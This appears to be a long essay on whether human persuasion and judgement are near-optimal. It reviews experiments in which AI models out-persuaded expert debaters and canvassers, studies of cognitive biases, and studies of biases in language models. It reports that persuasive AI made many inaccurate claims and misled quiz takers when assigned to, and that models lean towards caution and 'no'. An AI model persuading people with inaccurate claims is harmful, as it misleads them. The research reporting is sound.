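The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), argues that people in general are not gullible. Others could easily exploit a listener who believed everything, but rejecting everything would mean missing useful warnings and advice. If listening usually harmed people, selection would favour ignoring what others say, and persuaders would then gain nothing by talking. Mercier thinks people evolved "open vigilance", a set of mental mechanisms that accept most beneficial messages and reject most harmful ones (New York Journal of Books, *Not Born Yesterday*).

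Mercier's evidence includes failures of mass persuasion, ranging from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns, according to the University of New England's *Not Born Yesterday*. He told Freethink that the main problem today is that people accept too little new information. The finding that people believe most of what strangers tell them does not necessarily contradict this, because the listeners in those experiments usually had no opinion of their own about the story, whereas Mercier is mainly concerned with messages that contradict what people already think.

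A vigilant listener limits what any persuader can do, human or machine. Suppose that half of used cars are good, and that a buyer will pay only if she is at least 80 per cent sure of getting a good one. A salesman who praises every car tells her nothing, however eloquent he is. He does better if he brings in a mechanic who passes every good car and a quarter of the bad ones. Out of 200 cars, the mechanic passes 100 good and 25 bad, so a pass makes the buyer exactly 80 per cent sure, and she buys all 125. No salesman could sell her more, because at least 80 per cent of the cars she buys must be good, and only 100 of the 200 are.

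The buyer in this example knows how the mechanic behaves and reasons perfectly about it. Real listeners do neither, so persuaders may have more influence than the example suggests. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* argues that Mercier is right that people resist new ideas by default, but that he underestimates how well self-interested manipulation works. If the best human persuaders had already reached the limit set by their listeners, a machine could not beat them.

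### AI against debaters and canvassers

For some years, AI seemed only to match people at persuasion. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators did not differ in their effects on perceptions, attitudes or behaviour, but AI had less effect on people's intentions.

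Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested recent AI models against much stronger human opponents. In the first three of their four experiments, people recruited online in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with a persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unpolitical. The shifts in opinion, relative to that group, were:

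| Persuader | Shift towards the persuader's side (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and earned more if they were more persuasive. The tournament performers were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers, and the canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

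The AI moved people further than world-class debaters moved the same kind of listener, so the debaters had not reached the limit of human persuadability. Despite years of practice, the debaters moved people only 3.6 points further than random online workers did. Without the AI result, that small gap might have suggested that the listeners were setting the limit. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the persuasiveness of each of 275 people in the first two experiments, allowing for luck. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in those experiments.

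Coaching did not close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see which of their earlier conversations had persuaded people, and what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could have been chance.

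When the researchers held the AI to about the length and speed of a debater's messages, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.6. Without those limits, the AI produced 294 words almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. Over a whole conversation, the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words and a coached debater fewer than 300.

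### What makes AI persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had already tried to find out which features of an AI system matter most. Their three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Each change in the table shifted opinions by a few points at most, on top of whatever the model achieved without it:

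| Change | Extra shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Picking the most promising of several replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training on earlier conversations that worked (open models) | 0.26, possibly chance |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 |

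Larger models were more persuasive, but the training a model received after its initial training could matter more than its size. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the gain the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

To train for persuasion directly, the researchers built a second model that predicted how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn the AI wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. *Artificial Influence* (2023) had anticipated this advantage, comparing it to a team of speechwriters whose client picks the best speech. With this method a small, inexpensive model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from about 6 points to 9, at least matching a much larger version of GPT-4o.

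Personalisation had a surprisingly small effect, given how much people worry about it. The best-known evidence in its favour is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person on an assigned topic and side. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than when they debated a person who didn't have it. GPT-4 was therefore the more persuasive 64 per cent of the time (1.81/2.81), leaving aside ties. Without the information, GPT-4's odds were 22 per cent higher, a difference that could have been chance. The information did not make human opponents measurably more persuasive.

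However, a fair test of personalisation compares GPT-4 with and without the information. The paper originally reported a significant difference, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 49 per cent increase in the odds, with a 95 per cent interval from a 3 per cent decrease to a 128 per cent increase. Personalisation may still have a real benefit, but the much larger British experiments suggest that it is small. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

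The models seem to have persuaded people mainly through the amount of information they gave. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models one of eight instructions, including to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values and to draw out the listener's views before arguing. Models told to provide facts and evidence were the most persuasive. Those told to appeal to moral values or to draw out views first were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and 75 per cent among models trained by commercial developers. Better training mostly helped when it led the model to make more claims.

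The comparison with debaters supports the same conclusion. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely. But the coached debaters made only about five, judging by the reported increase, and were as persuasive as the slowed AI. They may have chosen better claims, or persuaded partly by other means.

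### What happened to accuracy

The AI's claims did not have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker, which agreed fairly closely with professionals, rated 81 per cent of the AI's claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When told to give facts and evidence, the newer version of GPT-4o was accurate 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive conversations, AI shifted opinions by 15.9 points and made about 22 claims, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. The average conversation had about six claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate.

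Making false claims does not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. False claims more likely appear because a model prompted to produce many facts runs out of reliable ones.

In the experiments with debaters, listeners were barely more likely to think their partner had lied when more of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). This is hard to reconcile with a strong form of Mercier's theory, although nobody could easily check dozens of claims during a conversation.

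### Can listeners protect themselves?

A quiz with right and wrong answers tests vigilance better than political opinions do. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders for persuading them. On about half the questions, chosen at random, the persuader had to argue for the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew their partner might not be helpful.

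People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent right. With a human persuader, they got 78.0 per cent right when the persuader argued for the truth and 62.4 per cent when the persuader tried to mislead them. With the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the persuader, the figures were 82.4 and 55.1 per cent. Averaged across the two kinds of question, people scored 70.2 per cent with a human persuader and 68.8 per cent with Claude, so listening did not improve their overall accuracy. A perfect listener would have picked out the good arguments and scored higher than people who worked alone.

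But people learned to distrust the AI. Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question. After quiz takers had stayed confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude on 60.5 per cent of questions, down from 72.6 per cent. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall, though it was better at misleading people. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that AI also loses influence when people think it is politically biased. This kind of vigilance depends more on the persuader's reputation than on spotting false claims.

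### Getting people to act

AI models can persuade people to act, which is different from winning an argument. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

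The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing (correlation 0.05). In the second, giving information about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who had disagreed with the petition, while the signatures it gained came mostly from people who already agreed. Supporters may need a prompt to act now more than they need new facts.

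The fourth experiment in the study with debaters tested whether AI could also beat professionals at raising money. Its 2,888 participants each had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and others talked to Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

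The donations are stronger evidence than questionnaire ratings because people gave up real money. But they gave at most a pound, which they had only just received, so the result doesn't show that AI could persuade someone to change their vote or give away their savings. The researchers also didn't test a slowed AI on donations. Since the number of facts matters less for action than for opinions, we can't assume that speed explains the AI's lead here too.

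### Outside the experiment

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the political conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a second £1 decision about four and a half months later. But an opinion that stays changed for months is unlikely to have been mere politeness towards the researchers, a common worry with self-reported attitudes.

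The larger difficulty is getting people to listen. Participants in the AI experiments were paid, and many stayed for a long, dense discussion they might have closed within seconds at home. Campaign experiments count everyone the campaign tried to reach under ordinary conditions, and they measure votes in contests people already know well. The AI experiments dealt with policies many people had thought less about. AI's lead over humans was also smaller among listeners who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. An effect of 13 points in an experiment is therefore compatible with an average effect of zero in elections.

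An AI persuader could make up for fading effects by talking to people repeatedly. It is unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether people would grow warier, as they did in the quiz.

### Is human persuasion near-optimal?

In typed conversations with strangers, AI has persuaded people more than the best human persuaders have, so those humans are clearly not close to the best possible performance. This refutes the strongest version of the claim that evolution perfected social skill, at least for persuasion under these conditions.

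The evidence better supports the idea that people persuade about as well as a brain can. When the AI wrote at human speed, it did no better than coached debaters, so its usual advantage in changing political opinions seems to come mostly from how much it knows and how fast it writes. The human persuaders also differed little from one another, and none stood out the way super-recognisers do at recognising faces. But a tie between people and a slowed AI doesn't prove that either is near-optimal. The researchers had given the AI a strategy built around large amounts of information, and another strategy might work better in short messages.

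Tirelessness explains less of AI's persuasive advantage than one might expect. *Artificial Influence* listed unlimited social stamina among AI's advantages, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no decline in people's performance over successive conversations. Stamina would matter more in a campaign lasting months than in a 14-minute conversation.

The format also put people at a disadvantage. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, while ordinary speech runs at around 150, so they could have said several times as much aloud, though they would still have needed the facts ready. Evolution could only have shaped how people persuade by voice and gesture, mostly among people who knew one another and would remember who had misled them. Mercier thinks that changing someone's mind usually takes established trust as well as sound arguments. The human persuaders in these experiments were strangers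 with no such trust to draw on, so the results don't show whether AI could out-argue a trusted friend.

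## Cognitive biases in judgement under uncertainty

Many decisions depend on how likely something is, for example that a lump is cancer or that a borrower will repay a loan. Probability theory gives the best answer that the evidence allows, so researchers can compare people's judgements with it. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from such a standard. People show dozens of biases, but these are weaker evidence against near-optimality than they seem, because a bias by itself shows only that people miss the strictest standard. Psychologists still disagree about how much better a brain could do.

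### Rules of thumb and their errors

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) argued that people judge probabilities with a few heuristics, rules of thumb that replace a hard calculation with an easier judgement. With the representativeness heuristic, people judge how likely a man is to be a librarian by how much he resembles a typical librarian. With availability, they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. With anchoring, they start from some number and adjust it, usually by too little.

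In one experiment, participants read short descriptions of people supposedly drawn at random from 100 professionals and estimated the chance that each was an engineer. One group heard that the 100 consisted of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other group heard the reverse. The odds that a given description belonged to an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high in the first group, since (70/30) ÷ (30/70) is 5.44, but both groups gave almost the same answers. One description, of a man called Dick, said nothing relevant to his profession, and people put the chance that he was an engineer at 50 per cent whichever mixture they had heard about. When they had no description, they used the proportions correctly.

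People also neglect sample size. Tversky and Kahneman told 95 students about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asked which recorded more days in a year on which over 60 per cent of the babies were boys. Fifty-three said the two would be about the same, and only 21 chose the smaller hospital. Small samples stray further from the average, so the smaller hospital would have about 55 such days and the larger one about 25.

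To demonstrate anchoring, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was above or below the number it showed. They then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw the number 10, and 45 per cent among those who saw 65. Paying for accuracy did not reduce the effect. People are also too sure of their estimates. When they gave ranges that should have contained the right answer 98 per cent of the time, the answer fell outside them about 30 per cent of the time.

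Experience often fails to correct these errors, even when it provides plenty of feedback. Flight instructors told Tversky and Kahneman that criticism worked and praise did harm, because trainees did worse after praise for a good landing and better after criticism for a bad one. But an unusually good landing is partly luck, so the next one will probably be worse whatever the instructor says. Psychologists with statistical training made similar mistakes when they relied on intuition, for instance by trusting the results of small studies.

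Tversky and Kahneman called the heuristics "quite useful" and economical, but their results undermined the common assumption in economics and psychology that people reason roughly as logic and probability theory prescribe.

### The medical-test problem

Suppose one person in 1,000 has a certain disease. A test detects every case, but is also positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. If someone chosen at random tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

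Out of 1,000 people, the one with the disease tests positive, and so do about 50 of the 999 without it. Only one in about 51 positive results is correct, so the chance is roughly 2 per cent. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same answer:

P(disease, given a positive test) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978), in *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, put a question like this to 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals. Eleven answered 2 per cent, while 27 answered 95 per cent. The question did not say how many cases the test missed, but that doesn't excuse answering 95 per cent, because missed cases would only lower the true figure.

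The usual mistake is to confuse the probability that someone with a disease tests positive with the probability that someone who tests positive has the disease. According to *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, a screening test for prostate cancer is positive in about 86 per cent of men who have the disease. This doesn't mean that a man with a positive result almost certainly has cancer, just as the fact that most professional basketball players are tall doesn't mean that most tall people play professional basketball.

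The mistake matters in practice because the chance that a positive result is correct can differ greatly between patients. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* gives the example of a prenatal screening test for chromosomal conditions. About 1 in 1,000 fetuses is affected when the mother is 20, and about 1 in 38 when she is 42. A positive result is correct 2 per cent of the time at age 20 and 34 per cent at age 42.

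People do much better when the problem uses counts of people instead of probabilities. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* works through a well-known version about breast cancer, in which 1 per cent of women have the disease. A mammogram is positive for 80 per cent of the women who have it and 9.6 per cent of those who don't. In counts, 10 women in 1,000 have breast cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do 95 of the other 990. The chance that a woman who tests positive has the disease is therefore 8 out of 103, or about 7.8 per cent.

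*Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites research by Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer in which doctors solved such problems 10 per cent of the time when given probabilities and 46 per cent when given counts. In *Are Humans Good Intuitive Statisticians After All?* (1996), Leda Cosmides and John Tooby gave students the Harvard problem, and the share who got it right rose from 12 to 76 per cent with counts. A later meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found a smaller average improvement, from about 4 to 24 per cent. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* reports that drawing the counts as a tree also helps.

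Cosmides and Tooby thought that counts help because our ancestors met events one at a time and never saw a probability written as a percentage. On this view, people have a good algorithm, but the usual wording doesn't trigger it. But counts also make the arithmetic easier. Someone who knows that 8 sick women and 95 healthy ones test positive needs only one addition and one division, because the counts take into account how rare the disease is. This would help any reasoner with limited working memory, whatever it had evolved to do. Even with counts, most people in the average experiment got the answer wrong.

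Doctors may also have learned to trust positive results because the people they test often have symptoms. If a quarter of such patients have the disease, a positive result from the same test, with its 5 per cent false-positive rate, is right about 87 per cent of the time. A doctor who takes every positive result at face value will usually be right about these patients, but will alarm many healthy people when screening the general public.

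### Which biases survived replication

The main biases in judgement have held up well when other researchers repeated the experiments, unlike many famous findings in psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) retested 13 effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. Anchoring was stronger than in the original experiments. People's choice between two responses to an epidemic still depended on whether the experimenters described lives saved or lives lost, though this effect was smaller than before. A version of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance corrects itself, also replicated.

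The clearest failures in that project were two priming studies, in which a glimpse of a flag or of money was supposed to change people's attitudes. Kahneman had relied on other priming research in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, and later admitted that he had put too much faith in studies with too few participants, an error he and Tversky had warned about decades earlier.

Replication can't show that a supposed bias is really a mistake, and belief in the "hot hand" may not be one. Many basketball fans believe that a player who has just scored is more likely to score again. In the 1980s, researchers compared players' success after hits and after misses, found no difference, and called the belief an illusion. In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018), Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo identified an error in probability that experts had been making for thirty years. Suppose you toss a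 fair coin three times and work out what share of the tosses that follow a head are also heads. Six of the eight possible sequences contain a toss that follows a head, and their shares average 5/12, not 1/2. For the same reason, a player with no hot hand should seem to do slightly worse after a hit, so finding no difference is evidence that some players do get hot and that the fans were at least partly right.

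### Heuristics that suit their environment

Gigerenzer defends human judgement mainly by arguing that simple heuristics work well in the environments where people use them. To judge which of two cities is larger, for example, someone might check whether either is a capital, then whether either has a major airport, and stop at the first difference. This ignores most of the available information, so a statistician might expect it to do worse than a method that uses all of it.

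When experience is scarce, a simple rule can do better than a method that gives every clue its own weight. The method has to estimate those weights, and with few examples it will partly fit coincidences that won't recur. A simple rule has less to estimate, so it makes fewer errors of this kind. *Learning From Small Samples* (Simsek and Buckmann, 2015) tested heuristics that rely on a single clue, consult clues one at a time, or count the clues on each side. Across 63 real-world data sets, these heuristics made substantial progress with only a few examples.

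Some apparent errors may also reflect what people have observed. In four tosses of a coin, a head followed immediately by a tail appears in 11 of the 16 possible sequences, while two heads in a row appear in only 8. Someone who has watched many short sequences might reasonably come to feel that a tail is due after a head. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, cite work by Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren that explains the gambler's fallacy this way. This makes the belief understandable, but a run of red still doesn't make black more likely on the next spin.

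The defence is good for human judgement in ordinary life, but it gives little reason to think that machines couldn't improve on that judgement. Crude rules have an advantage because one person sees few examples. That advantage shrinks as examples accumulate, and a machine can learn from the records of millions of patients or loans. It can also use the same crude rules when data are scarce.

### Errors that avoid costlier errors

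Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, argue that many biases evolved because some mistakes do more harm than others. A well-designed smoke alarm gives many false warnings, because an alarm that goes off when someone makes toast is only annoying, while a missed fire may kill the whole household.

Suppose that fleeing from a rustle in the grass costs 1 unit of effort, and that staying when there is a snake costs 99. If p is the probability of a snake, fleeing is worthwhile when

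99 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which holds for any p above 1 per cent. When the chance of a snake is 2 per cent, someone who flees every time will be wrong 98 times out of 100 and will still have the better policy. An experimenter who counted only the errors would call this person badly biased.

However, this justifies cautious actions, not false beliefs. A person could correctly believe that there is probably no snake and still run. McKay and Efferson raised this objection in *The Subtleties of Error Management* (2010), asking why selection would distort the belief when it could adjust the behaviour. Perhaps a brain can produce an exaggerated fear more easily than it can estimate a risk accurately and weigh the consequences of each mistake. If so, the distorted belief will do harm whenever those consequences change, as when someone who is afraid of flying drives instead. A machine that keeps its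 estimates separate from its goals could change its behaviour as soon as the consequences changed.

### Reasoning as a tool for argument

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that people evolved to reason mainly to convince others and evaluate what others tell them, and that finding the truth on one's own was at most a secondary use. This would explain confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, because a person trying to win an argument has little use for evidence against their own side. The section on persuasion covers Mercier's related theory of vigilant listeners.

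The theory predicts that people will reason much better in groups, where others look for the flaws they miss. One suitable test is a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards they need to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Most choose E, often with the 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing behind the 4 could. David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 9 per cent of students solved the problem alone, and about 75 per cent of groups did. Any theory would predict some improvement, because a group can succeed whenever one member sees the answer and can explain it. But the groups did much better than this would predict. If 9 per cent of people can solve the problem, a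 group of five has only a 38 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

Mercier and Sperber also expect people to judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Mercier and other colleagues later tested this by tricking participants into thinking an argument they had given a few minutes earlier came from someone else. More than half of those who fell for the trick rejected their own argument.

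If Mercier and Sperber are right, human reasoning may be well adapted to debate. Its faults when one person uses it to find the truth would then be an example of what Bostrom and Sandberg call value discordance. Evolution favoured reasoning that served a different purpose from ours, so we have no reason to expect it to be near a ceiling for our purposes. Sotala similarly suggests that a mind that didn't hold beliefs for their social usefulness could be far better at finding correct theories. But a single mind that criticised its own ideas as strictly as other people's would mostly gain an advantage that a well-run scientific community already has.

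### The best use of limited time

Resource rationality, which judges a way of thinking by how well it uses limited time and computation, is the most general of these defences. Lieder and Griffiths express it as a choice among all the heuristics that a given brain could run. The best one maximises

expected value of the resulting decision − expected cost of the thinking

where the cost includes whatever else the brain could have done with the same time and effort. People don't have to solve this problem themselves, since evolution and learning may already have found a good heuristic for them. Exact calculation is seldom possible in any case. There are more than 3 million ways in which six variables could cause one another, for example, and a full use of Bayes' theorem would have to consider them all.

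People often seem to judge by imagining only one or a few possibilities. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which people were told that a cake had been in the oven for 45 minutes and predicted its total baking time. The median answer closely matched the best possible prediction, but individual answers had about the same distribution as the baking times of real cakes, as if each person had thought of one or two cakes and given their baking times.

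Relying on so few examples looks careless, but it can be the best policy when thinking takes time. Suppose you can drive to the airport by the bridge or the tunnel, and the bridge is faster on 70 per cent of days. You can't state this figure, but your memory lets you imagine a typical day, and 70 per cent of the days you imagine favour the bridge. If you choose at random, you will be right half the time. If you imagine one day and follow it, you will be right

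0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent

of the time. If you imagine three days and follow the majority, you will choose the bridge 78.4 per cent of the time and be right

0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 = 61 per cent

of the time. Even with unlimited thought you would be right only 70 per cent of the time, because traffic is unpredictable.

Now suppose that acting on a choice takes 10 units of time, that each imagined day takes 1 more, and that you make such choices repeatedly. The table also shows what happens when imagining a day takes only 0.01 units, as it might for a much faster mind:

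| Days imagined | Right choices (per cent) | Right choices per 1,000 units of time, at 1 unit a day | The same, at 0.01 units a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 58 | 52.7 | 57.9 |
| 3 | 61 | 47.2 | 61.2 |
| 25 | 69 | 19.8 | 67.6 |

The slower mind does best by imagining one day, which improves its choice enough to justify the time, while imagining two more does not. The faster mind does best by imagining 25 days, and makes 28 per cent more correct choices in the same time. Both use the same algorithm, with the number of imagined days that is best for their own hardware. An algorithm can therefore be optimal for a brain and still leave room for a faster machine to do better, although here no amount of speed would make more than 70 per cent of choices correct.

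The best number of samples also depends on the penalty for mistakes. In the example, a wrong choice only wastes time. If it also lost as much as a right choice gains, the slower mind would do best by imagining five days. Vul and colleagues averaged over easy and hard choices and found that, with penalties of this size, one sample is best if acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. In their analysis, most of the possible gain in accuracy comes from the first sample.

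Researchers have explained several classic biases in this way. Adjusting further from an anchor takes time, so it may be sensible to stop before reaching the best estimate. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that people remember and imagine extreme events too often because a limited mind should attend to the possibilities that matter most for its decision. Lieder and Griffiths note that, as the theory predicts, people are less likely to base a choice on a single sample when rewards are higher. It is harder to explain why paying people for accurate answers did not reduce anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, though the payments may have been too small.

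Resource rationality is useful for finding explanations, but it is difficult to refute. When its predictions fail, researchers can revise their assumptions about what the brain is able to do, and Lieder and Griffiths include this step in their method. A skilled theorist could probably find some set of limits that makes almost any error look sensible. The most convincing tests fix the limits in advance and measure how far people fall short of the best performance possible within them. In one series of planning tasks, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, and their choice of what to think about next agreed with the best strategy about 55 per cent of the time. In simple visual judgements, people collected more evidence than was worth their time, although psychologists usually say people judge too hastily. Lieder and Griffiths say it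 is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

### Experts and simple formulas

Comparing expert judgement with statistical formulas is a stricter test, because people can work out many of these formulas with a pencil. If a formula beats an expert who has the same information, the size and speed of the brain can't fully explain why the expert did worse.

The psychologist Paul Meehl drew attention to the comparison between experts and formulas in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Experts such as psychiatrists and parole officers use their judgement to combine facts about a person and predict, say, whether the person will commit another crime. A formula gives each fact a fixed number of points and adds them up. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) reviewed 136 such comparisons in medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate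 on average. They were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and experts were clearly more accurate in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

Inconsistency is one reason why experts are less accurate than simple formulas. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinicians who used personality-test scores to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements, without using the correct diagnoses. The formulas were generally more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Such a formula copies the expert's judgement, including mistaken views about which scores matter, but it always gives the same answer for the same scores. A clinician's answer may change because they are tired or still thinking about the previous patient.

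Experts also gain confidence for bad reasons. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people feel surer of a prediction when all the evidence points the same way, even if it does so only because the pieces overlap. They added that psychologists who interview job candidates remain confident in their impressions even when they know such interviews predict performance poorly.

Meehl recognised that experts sometimes know things a formula leaves out. A formula might correctly predict each week that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who hears that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Such exceptions seem to be rarer than experts think, since otherwise experts would outperform formulas more often. Before a formula can be used, people must also decide which facts to record and, in many cases, judge them by eye. People seem to be good at noticing which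 facts matter but worse at combining them into a prediction.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that human judgement is already the best a brain can manage. A defender could reply that a brain needs methods that work for everything, while formulas exist only for narrow questions on which somebody has collected hundreds of cases. That may explain why people don't naturally think in formulas, but not why professionals who make the same kind of prediction every day, and could look up the formula, so often prefer their own judgement.

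### Biases in language models

Large language models, the most capable AI systems today, learn mostly from text that people wrote and show many of the same biases as people. Early writers on advanced AI had expected machines to avoid these biases by design. *plenty of room above us* held that engineers could build machines from the ground up to approximate ideal reasoning with probabilities. Sotala suggested that a digital mind might never have such biases, or might edit them out.

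Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of experiments on 18 biases that affect business decisions. The models made human-like errors in nearly half of the experiments. Both could be overconfident, but they generally avoided neglecting base rates, the mistake people make in the medical-test problem. They also avoided the sunk-cost fallacy, which means continuing with a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at problems whose answer could be calculated, but it sometimes showed stronger biases on questions of preference. Malberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models.

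Models also show some biases more strongly than people do, and have others that people lack. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compared several models with people on moral dilemmas. Both tended to prefer harm from inaction to harm from action, but the models did so more strongly. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", and often reversed their advice when a dilemma was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite choice. People did not show this pattern.

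Models may share people's biases partly because they learn to predict text that contains human errors, and so learn to reproduce some of them. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) examined which stage of training matters most, by taking models that had learned from different bodies of text and swapping the smaller sets of examples that later teach a model to follow instructions. A model's pattern of biases depended more on its original training than on these later examples. But later training can also add biases. Cheung and colleagues traced the preference for inaction and for "no" to the training that turns a model into a chatbot, perhaps because developers reward caution.

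A model may also avoid a bias only because the problem was in its training data. Tversky and Kahneman's problems appear in many textbooks along with the answers, so a model may answer the hospital question correctly from memory rather than by reasoning about sample size. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in these experiments, and GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 on problems that can be solved by calculation suggests that such errors may disappear quickly. A model that can write and run a short program can solve the medical-test problem exactly, even if its unaided answer would be wrong.

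Language models can also take more samples than a person would have time for. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang and colleagues (2022) had a model work through each problem many times and give its most common answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of school mathematics problems from about 57 to 74 per cent. This is the airport example with samples that take little time. But taking the most common answer removes only the errors that vary between attempts. If a bias in its training makes a model give the same wrong answer most often, asking it forty times only makes it more certain that this answer will be chosen.

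## Forecasting and mental simulation

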